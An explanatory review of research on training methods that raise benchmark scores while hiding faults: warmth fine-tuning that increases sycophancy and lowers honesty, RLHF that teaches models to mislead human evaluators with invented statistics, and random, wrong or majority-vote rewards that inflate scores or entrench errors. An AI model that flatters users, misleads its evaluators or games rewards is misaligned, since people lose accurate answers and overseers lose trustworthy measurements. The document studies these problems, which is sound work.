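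Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on conversations that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold style, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The warm and cold models were trained on versions of the same conversations, rewritten by the same model, so neither the conversations nor the rewriting model can by itself explain the warm models' errors. The training settings were also identical for Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, but GPT-4o's cold version needed a lower learning rate, which makes that comparison less controlled.

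The cold run doesn't completely isolate the effect of warmth, because cold and warm replies may differ in other ways and training on direct answers might itself help. Llama-70B, for instance, became 4 to 8 points more accurate after cold training, so the gap between its cold and warm versions overstates the harm done by warmth.

In another run, the researchers left the models unchanged and asked for warmth in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Sycophancy still increased, though less strongly and less consistently, so the effect does not depend on fine-tuning. Llama-70B's results in the preprint are a small example of a score rising while sycophancy grew. The warm prompt raised the model's accuracy from 78.6% to 80.7% with sad users who stated no belief, but lowered it from 71.9% to 68.2% with sad users who stated a false belief.

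### Whether warmth was the cause

None of these runs trained a model on the original, unrewritten ShareGPT replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using 15,870 conversations and three models of about 8 billion parameters each. On average, training on the original replies lowered TriviaQA and TruthfulQA scores by 7.0 points each, while training on warm rewrites lowered them by 6.7 and 5.7 points. They conclude that much of the damage comes from training on conversations unlike the tests, and that warmth is not the root cause.

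This is a serious objection to the claim about plain factual accuracy, at least in small models. It is weaker for larger ones, because the cold version of Qwen-32B had trained on the same conversations and lost at most 1.3 points in any condition. The objection also barely weakens the sycophancy result. The sycophancy test that Shi and colleagues used makes the model choose between two answers, and their models picked the sycophantic one about 95% of the time before any training, so the rate could hardly rise.

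Another of their experiments fits the warmth findings better than their title suggests. They put together 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and one with a tone suited to the subject. After warm training, most general scores held up fairly well. But on questions from the MASK honesty benchmark, the share of honest answers fell in all three models:

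| Model | Before training | After warm training | After training with a suitable tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

After warm training, Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score nearly halved, while its other nine scores on a percentage scale rose by 1.7 points on average. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so chance may explain part of the smaller drops, and it measures dishonesty under pressure, which is a different fault from sycophancy. Still, both sets used the same user messages, and training on the warm replies reduced honesty in every model.

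*Emergent sycophancy*, a small independent experiment, also included a neutral control, trained on ordinary GPT-4o replies. Other versions were trained on warm and cold rewrites of those replies, and each version was then tested in ten-step conversations with a simulated user who slipped into delusion. The warm version did worse than the control and the cold version did better. However, the experiment used only nine conversation scripts, and its author read the transcripts and found the versions "more similar than different".

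The same author had trouble reproducing the original question-answering result. When the user asserted a wrong answer, about as many of the model's answers improved as got worse. The author also doubted some TruthfulQA questions, such as one about what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, for which the answer marked correct is "you might knock something over". The author did not have the original code or data, so a difference in set-up may explain the discrepancy.

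The evidence that these models became more sycophantic is therefore fairly good, but how much warmth contributed is still disputed. The dispute matters little to someone relying on the average score, because whichever feature of the training caused the increase, MMLU and GSM8K scores showed almost no sign of it in Qwen-32B or Llama-70B.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

Some headline scores, such as LMArena ratings, measure human approval. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval can rise while correctness stays the same. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, and checked whether it made the model's wrong answers more convincing. This fault is close to sycophancy,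 but the model need not agree with anything the user has said.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model built for this task, and another with a general-purpose one built from LMArena votes. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

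The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer, while the students could run the programs and had ten minutes.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
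| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes on the later answers, although they spent as long on them as on the earlier ones. Their comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. The trained model invented authoritative-looking statistics, and it argued consistently where the earlier model had contradicted itself. Its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward, the resulting models misled people far less.

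Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they tried to build on the code, their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. During training, the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the programming task, the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

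Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming runs. They also accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead, and note that this has happened in released systems trained on users' own reactions.

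In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend both choices as realistic. They argue that many companies cut long inputs to save computation, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. But they had not mentioned either choice in their paper and had presented the training as standard practice.

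Despite this criticism, the experiment still shows that people approved of the trained models' answers more often, even though those answers were hardly more correct. But it no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF tends to produce this result, which depended at least partly on a reward model that could not check the facts and a language model that often lacked access to them.

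## Benchmark gains from random and wrong rewards

In mathematics training, a program can compare each answer with a key, which seems to avoid the problem of a reward model that cannot check the facts. However, at least some models' benchmark scores rise substantially even when the rewards are random or go only to wrong answers. A developer therefore cannot conclude from higher accuracy alone that the rewards were mostly right, and so that the model had few errors to learn from them.

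### Training with checkable answers

This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes its most common form, the GRPO algorithm. The model writes several responses to a question, say 16. A checker extracts the final answer from each response and gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in responses with positive scores more likely and those in responses with negative scores less likely.

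This procedure runs the same way whether or not the rewards are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much correctness matters by changing only the reward rule. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, it scored 49.4%.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
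|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matches the model's own most frequent answer | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | it matches a most frequent answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Rewarding responses by coin flip thus produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses also eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. The model stayed unchanged only when no response was rewarded.

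Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from random and wrong-answer rewards, or got worse, although correct rewards still helped OLMo considerably. The advantage of correct rewards was also clearer on the 2025 AIME exams, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. On those exams, the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Clipping and existing habits

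A coin flip is as likely to reward a bad response as a good one, so its upward and downward pushes on any token's probability should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues argue that they don't cancel completely because of clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much any one update can change the model. Once a token has become 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote the responses, further upward pushes on it have no effect, and the same is true of downward pushes once it has become 20% less likely.

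Only one of these limits can apply to a token the model already strongly prefers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. A 20% rise would take it to 1.02, which is impossible, so GRPO never blocks upward pushes, but it blocks downward pushes once the probability drops below 0.68. The token therefore tends to become more likely even when the rewards are random. At a probability of 0.5, both limits are within reach and their effects roughly cancel.

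On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a useful tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. Before training on random rewards, it did so in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without. After the training, 95.6% of its answers included code.

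Shao and colleagues also encouraged the Python habit directly. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points. This is good evidence that encouraging a seldom-used habit can account for a large gain. The habit doesn't account for all of the gain from training, because rewarding only wrong answers that didn't use Python still produced the full gain on MATH-500.

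The evidence that clipping causes these gains is weaker. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved accuracy reliably, but the runs were unstable and some reached high accuracy by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly the opposite result. Its runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping declined. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by the paper's calculation, the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This calculation is a weaker objection than the runs without clipping, because under random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to zero and the correction may not.

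### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues propose instead that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500 before. Problems and solutions from public benchmarks are all over the internet, and a model trained on web text can memorise them, which researchers call contamination. To check, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2.0%.

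This is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of the benchmark. To test whether memorisation also explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, given for every wrong answer and no correct one, quickly ruined the model's performance.

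Besides being new, the fresh problems differ from MATH-500 in that they are long calculations with many decimal places, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the type of problem.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the trained model. During training on wrong-answer rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of problem and answer. This did not happen in Llama or OLMo. They traced the effect to a group of middle layers and could raise or lower the model's accuracy on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there. On LiveMathBench the model improved only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or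 random. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may also reflect how researchers measured the starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to the wording around a question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, almost as much as the gain from random rewards.

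Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard markers placed around a user's message, also substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the level it reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern in an essay on several reinforcement learning papers, starting with *Spurious Rewards*. They compare the scores in those papers with official or standardised results for the same models.

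A checker can also miss correct answers that a model writes in the wrong place before training. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored the outputs of four pairs of released models, each with one version from before training with correct rewards and one from after. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82% of the reported gain disappeared once the scoring program also accepted answers stated outside a box. But on mathematics problems, including MATH-500, both versions boxed nearly all their answers, and format contributed almost nothing to the gain. Lyu did not test models trained on random rewards, so these results don't show how much format contributed to those models' gains.

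### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues doubt that contamination is the whole explanation, because they also saw gains in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. In one run with random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much, although its training data may have included the benchmark.

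They attribute this to the share of responses that are correct to begin with. If 14 of 16 responses are correct, a coin flip can wrongly reward at most two, and most of its mistakes are failures to reward a correct answer. If only a few are correct, it often rewards wrong ones. The explanation fits their results, but the Llama model is a poor test of contamination because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, both the model it was built on and the one it learned from showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

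In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by testing on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They took checkpoints of OLMo 2 from different stages of its original training and trained each one further with either correct or random rewards. At the end of the main stage, which uses mostly web text, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random ones added only 4.3. Soon after the start of the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen data, the model solved 13.5%. Random rewards then added 26.8 points on average, with four of the eight runs ending between 59.0% and 77.5%.

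Gains this large on new problems show that memorised answers cannot explain every case. But the gains were erratic. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the responses alone explained the difference, by training the earlier and later checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more in both versions of the experiment. It gained 4.5 points to the earlier checkpoint's 0.6 when the earlier one had written the responses, and 13.7 to 2.9 when the later one had. Both checkpoints were trained on the same number of correct responses in each version, so something else about the later checkpoint must have mattered.

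In another experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens. As long as the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, some runs still raised a checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never rose above 23%. The model had neither meaningful questions nor informative rewards in the successful runs, so the improvement must have drawn on abilities it already had. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from controlled experiments, finding that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the starting model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

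The mechanism behind these gains is still disputed. Gupta and Joshi list clipping, contamination and model strength as rival explanations. They consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. The explanations are also compatible, because reciting a memorised answer and writing Python are both behaviours that a model already favours.

### Rewards for wrong answers

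Unlike coin flips, wrong-answer rewards consistently favour particular errors, so the 24.1-point gain from them is surprising. Mislabelled data now appears to explain part of it. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues used. They removed 16.4% of the examples, mostly because the answer was correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise the same answer written in a different form.

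Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that remained. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training on format alone. This weakens the claim that wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones. But with one attempt at each problem, the model still did better than it had before training.

With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Its average score had risen, but it could solve a narrower range of problems. It also earned much more reward on the wrong labels, which were its own wrong answers, than on correct ones. Zhu and Kang interpret this as the model exploiting its existing mistakes. The gap is a warning sign that training may have reinforced those mistakes, and the usual single-attempt score did not reveal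 it.

Some wrong rewards lower scores. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the correct answer to each problem, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Unlike a coin-flip reward, this reward depended on the model's answer, which had to match the arbitrary number.

### What a gain shows about the reward

The argument from random rewards holds whichever explanation is right. Mao and colleagues prove that if rewards are independent coin flips and nobody uses the answer key to steer or stop training, a different key would leave the training unchanged. Any average gain must then come from something other than information about which answers are correct. A gain on MATH-500 is therefore not proof that the rewards were sound.

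A benchmark gain can still be some evidence that the rewards were informative, depending on the model. Random rewards rarely raised the scores of the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, so a clear gain in those models would suggest that the rewards were informative. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a gain is likely even if they were not. This matters because most of the research uses Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one.

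A researcher can estimate how much the correct answers contributed by training a second copy of the model with random rewards. In the original experiment, training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 more than training with random rewards. The 7.7 points are a better estimate of that contribution than the full 29.1. Gupta and Joshi recommend this kind of comparison, as does the summary published with *Spurious Rewards*.

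A gain from random rewards can still be a real improvement if the model uses a good method more often, since it will then solve more problems. A gain from memorised answers will not carry over to new problems. Random rewards do not favour any particular error, so their use does not show that the model has learned a fault. They may still strengthen errors that the model already tends to make. Checking for this requires comparing the model's answers to the same problems before and after training.

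## Self-training followed problem by problem

Error reinforcement seems most likely in majority-vote training, where a model's own wrong answers can become the labels it learns from. Researchers have followed individual problems through this kind of training. In some runs, the model became almost certain of wrong answers while its benchmark scores rose. In others, wrong labels did surprisingly little harm, and the model corrected some of its wrong answers.

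### Why the majority answer grows

Majority-vote training is a loop. In most of the experiments in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the model answers 16 questions 32 times each in every round. The training program labels each question with its most frequent answer, rewards the responses that match, and updates the model once. The updated model's answers then determine the labels for the next round.

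He and colleagues worked out what the loop does to a single question. They assume that training seeks a high reward but pays a penalty for moving far from the model it started the round with. A constant, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Let *p* be the share of responses that give the majority answer. If training fully optimised this objective before drawing new labels, the share would become

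*p*′ = *p* × e^(1/β) ÷ (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

The formula is simpler when written in odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Each full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in 60% of its responses, the correct answer in 30%, and various other answers in the remaining 10%. Suppose also that β has the value at which the odds double each round. The odds of the wrong answer start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and then go to 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48:

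| Full rounds of training | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 19% |
| 2 | 86% | 11% |
| 3 | 92% | 6% |
| 5 | 98% | 1.5% |

If the correct answer had started at 60%, the same five rounds would have raised it to 98%. On a test of ten questions, where seven start with the correct answer at 60% and three start like the one in the table, average accuracy would rise from 51% to 69%. The developer would see a gain of 18 points, even though the model had gone from usually wrong to almost always wrong on three questions.

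Real training makes one small update before it draws new labels, so it covers only part of this distance each time. He and colleagues prove that the majority share still approaches 100% if the most frequent answer stays the same from round to round and every update makes at least some minimum progress. The remaining gap then eventually shrinks by at least a roughly constant proportion each round.

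They checked this on four problems from MATH-500, training on each one separately and sampling 1,024 responses per round. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the responses. After 50 updates, each had kept its lead throughout and reached between 98.5% and 99.8%. Training can therefore make an answer nearly universal even if few responses give it at first.

The GRPO algorithm can give weak majorities extra influence. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a share *f* of the responses matches the label, each matching response gets a score of √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*). This is 0.58 if three quarters of the responses match and 3 if only a tenth do. A wrong answer that wins the vote with a tenth of the responses therefore gets about five times as much reinforcement per response as one that wins with three quarters.

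Their remedy is to reinforce the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the vote and leads by more than 12.5 points. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method, which also penalises rare and uncertain answers, averaged 49.3% over five benchmarks, against 41.6% for plain majority voting. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, Minerva, on which plain majority voting peaked at 14.5% and then got much worse. The 41.6% average includes that peak, so it does not reflect the later decline. But the thresholds would not have helped in the worked example above, where the wrong answer had 60% of the vote and led by 30 points.

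### Wrong majorities and sampling noise

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a vote can produce a wrong label. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance because the program sampled only a few responses.

They analyse the simplest case, in which a question has only two possible answers. The probability that the vote misses the model's most probable answer falls exponentially as the number of samples grows. More samples therefore protect a correct majority from bad luck. They also protect a wrong one, as the binomial distribution shows:

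| Samples per question | Chance of a wrong label if the model is right 60% of the time | Chance of a wrong label if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

With 101 samples, the vote typically splits about 60 to 40 in both cases, so the size of the majority doesn't show which case applies. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong but decisive majority generally can't be identified without outside information. Their training method addresses only the sampling noise.

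### Training on one problem at a time

The theory predicts that training will mostly strengthen whatever answer a model already prefers. To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, going over each problem 100 times. They used the model's own confidence in a response as the reward instead of voting, and measured it by the average log-probability of the response's tokens. In their analysis, this reward has a sharpening effect similar to that of voting.

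They then followed the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token. On 22 of the 25 problems, this answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more likely to give it. On the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

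A further experiment showed that training on one problem can affect answers to others. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. All six copies learned to solve two problems that they had not trained on. However, the model had also gone from wrong to right on those two problems when it trained on them directly. The correct answers were evidently easy for it to learn, so this doesn't show that training on errors repairs other errors in general.

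Wang and colleagues similarly tracked a whole benchmark, recording which MATH-500 problems each model could solve by majority vote before they trained it on the questions without the answers. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could still solve about 90% of the problems it had solved initially, and it also solved some that the initial vote had got wrong. It no longer solved the other roughly 10% of the problems it had initially solved.

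### Thirty-two problems with wrong labels

The strongest evidence that benchmark scores can rise while training reinforces errors comes from a run in which nearly every label was wrong. He et al. sampled 64 responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to each of the about 17,000 mathematics problems in DAPO-17k. They then trained the model with majority-vote labels on 32 problems for which the most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote.

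During training, each label came from only eight responses, so a label was occasionally correct by chance. At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 labels matched the answer key. After 100 steps none did, while the responses to each problem increasingly agreed with one another. The agreed answers were wrong, so training was reinforcing the model's errors, and the model must have been getting nearly all of its attempts at these problems wrong.

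Yet the model's scores rose on the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, both American mathematics contests. Someone who looked only at those scores would have correctly concluded that the training helped on average, but could not have told from them that the model had become consistently wrong on the problems it was practising.

The experiment used one small model, and the two contests contain only 30 and 40 problems. The researchers also chose the 32 problems because their majority answers were wrong, so the run shows that the combination is possible but not how common it is.

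He and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few dozen answers individually without changing much elsewhere. As evidence, they measured how far training shifted the model's responses to its training problems. After 600 updates on an ordinary set of 32 problems, the shift was about half as large as after the same number of updates on 512 problems. This helps explain why the wrong labels did no general damage, but it doesn't explain the gains. A plausible reason for the gains is that training strengthened useful habits the model already had, as happens with random rewards, though nobody has tested this for the 32-problem run.

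Wang and colleagues got a different result when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME and tested it on the same problems. The labels were almost always wrong, agreement among the responses approached 100%, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was small, but the comparison shows how much the choice of test matters. Testing on the training problems exposed the failure, whereas the benchmark scores in the 32-problem run came from other problems.

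### Rise followed by collapse

Majority-vote training eventually damages the model's overall performance as the number of training problems grows. He et al. trained the same small model for 600 updates on sets of different sizes. Its performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while the labels became less accurate. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

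On the full set of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with the answer key. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often, while its accuracy on contest problems fell. The researchers tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, penalties and numbers of responses, but performance eventually got worse under almost every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

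Taking more samples per question made training less stable. The model collapsed within 180 updates with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16, but it remained stable for a whole pass through the data with eight or fewer. Larger samples give less noisy labels, but they also make training concentrate faster on whichever answer is ahead.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports the same pattern in the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its average accuracy on three sets of unseen contest problems roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 updates. Then the training reward suddenly jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question. Because the reward measured agreement among the model's own answers, giving the same answer every time earned the maximum reward.

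Developers can avoid the collapse by keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when the score on them peaks. This preserves the average gain but doesn't undo any errors that training has already made more frequent, and developers are least likely to look for those errors when the score is at its peak.

### How wrong labels can cancel

The sharpening theory can't account for all the gains. If training only pushed the model towards its initial majority answer on each question, the trained model could never be more accurate than the original model's majority vote. But He and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded this limit on the 2024 AIME. Before majority-vote training, the model's majority vote over 1,024 responses was right 50.8% of the time. After training on the same problems, its individual responses were right 68.1% of the time, so training must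 have turned some wrong majorities into right ones.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how this can happen. The theorem treats each question in isolation, but all questions share the model's parameters. Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, a direction for adjusting those parameters, and training adds the gradients into one update. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions' gradients caused the rest.

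A wrong label therefore has little influence even on its own question. The first batch in their main experiment contained 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong but some responses were right. The researchers calculated that the update would make correct answers more likely for 82% of these questions, despite the wrong label.

#### Shrinkage and misdirection

To measure the total effect of wrong labels, Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority-vote labels with the update that the answer key would have produced from the same responses. They split the difference into two parts:

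majority-vote update = (1 − shrinkage) × answer-key update + sideways part

*Shrinkage* is the share of the answer-key update that is lost. It slows learning, much as a lower learning rate would, without changing the update's direction. *Misdirection* is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the answer-key update. It measures how far wrong labels push the model off course.

Misdirection depends on whether the errors point the same way, a property Wilson and colleagues call error coherence. Suppose 64 questions have wrong labels and each pushes the model one unit sideways. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and add up to about √64, or 8 units. If all 64 point the same way, they add up to 64 units. Correct labels share a direction to some extent, so their combined effect eventually grows almost in proportion to the batch size. In a large enough batch,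 it outweighs unrelated errors, however common they are, but not errors that share a direction, because their combined effect grows just as fast.

They tested the idea by corrupting correct rewards for responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They flipped rewards at random in one version, and in the other flipped about the same number by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. They then estimated the alignment between the corrupted update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

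| Share of rewards flipped | Alignment after random flips | Alignment after flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips at a 20% rate shrink the expected update to 60% of its length but leave its direction unchanged. If the same number of flips follow a shared rule, the update turns most of the way towards an unrelated direction, and at about 30% it points slightly away from the correct one. It is therefore hard to judge the damage from an error rate without also knowing how the errors are related.

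Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips. Before training, the estimated alignment between majority-vote and answer-key updates was between 1.00 and 1.01 on five Qwen and Llama models. Errors on different questions were hardly more similar to one another than errors from a purely random reward.

### Repaired and broken problems

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with majority-vote labels and once with the answer key. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which appeared in the training data, taking 64 responses to each. After 20 steps with majority-vote labels, the results were:

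| Majority answer before training | Problems | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 66 | 13 | 53 |
| Right | 68 | 65 | 3 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because a narrow majority can flip when the model answers again. The researchers estimated how often by splitting one model's 64 responses into two halves and comparing the majorities. Between the halves, 7% of wrong majorities became right and 13% of right ones became wrong. The repair rate of 20% is well above the 7% expected by chance, and the breakage rate of 4% is below the expected 13%. Training therefore repaired some wrong majorities on new problems, and the three breakages are no evidence that it harmed any.

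This seriously challenges the expectation that majority-vote training mainly entrenches errors. A table of net gains would have shown only that there were ten more correct majorities, while the separate counts also show that very few correct majorities were lost.

The table doesn't show whether the original wrong answers became more common on the 53 problems that stayed wrong, because it records only the most frequent answer to each problem. Checking this would mean comparing the shares of responses that gave the original wrong answer and the correct answer before and after training. This can be done with the existing 64 responses per problem, without a new experiment.

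The run with the answer key would have to serve as a control. In that run, the average share of responses agreeing with the majority rose from 38% to 51% over 20 steps, so some increase in agreement is a normal result of training. It would count against majority-vote labels if they increased agreement on wrong answers more than the answer key did.

On the training questions, the gap between the share of responses that matched the majority vote and the share that were correct grew from 9 to 15 points in the majority-vote run. In the run with the answer key, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. The model that learned from votes was therefore putting more weight on wrong majority answers, although this average doesn't show on which questions.

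After all 20 training steps, majority-vote accuracy on all 500 problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote labels and to 84.5% with the answer key. At step 10, doubling the batch had not closed the gap, so misdirection within single updates cannot be the only cause. Errors may also build up slowly across updates. Over nine steps, they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, though far more slowly than the correct signal.

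### Which errors are at risk

The results from He and colleagues and from Wilson and colleagues are less contradictory than they look, because the training runs were so different. The 32-problem run repeated the same problems, so each wrong label could affect training many times. Wilson's runs drew 256 questions per step from a pool of 29,000 and lasted 26 steps, so they used less than a quarter of the pool. They also ended long before the stage at which the larger runs of He and colleagues collapsed.

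The cancellation may also be weaker in other settings. Wilson and colleagues measured update directions in five models but trained only one, a Qwen model on mathematics, which is a favourable case. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted different shares of the labels in several fields. Qwen models tolerated a lot of corruption in mathematics. Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph problems generalised worse once half or more of the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward rose about as fast with corrupted labels as with clean ones, which suggests it was memorising the wrong answers.

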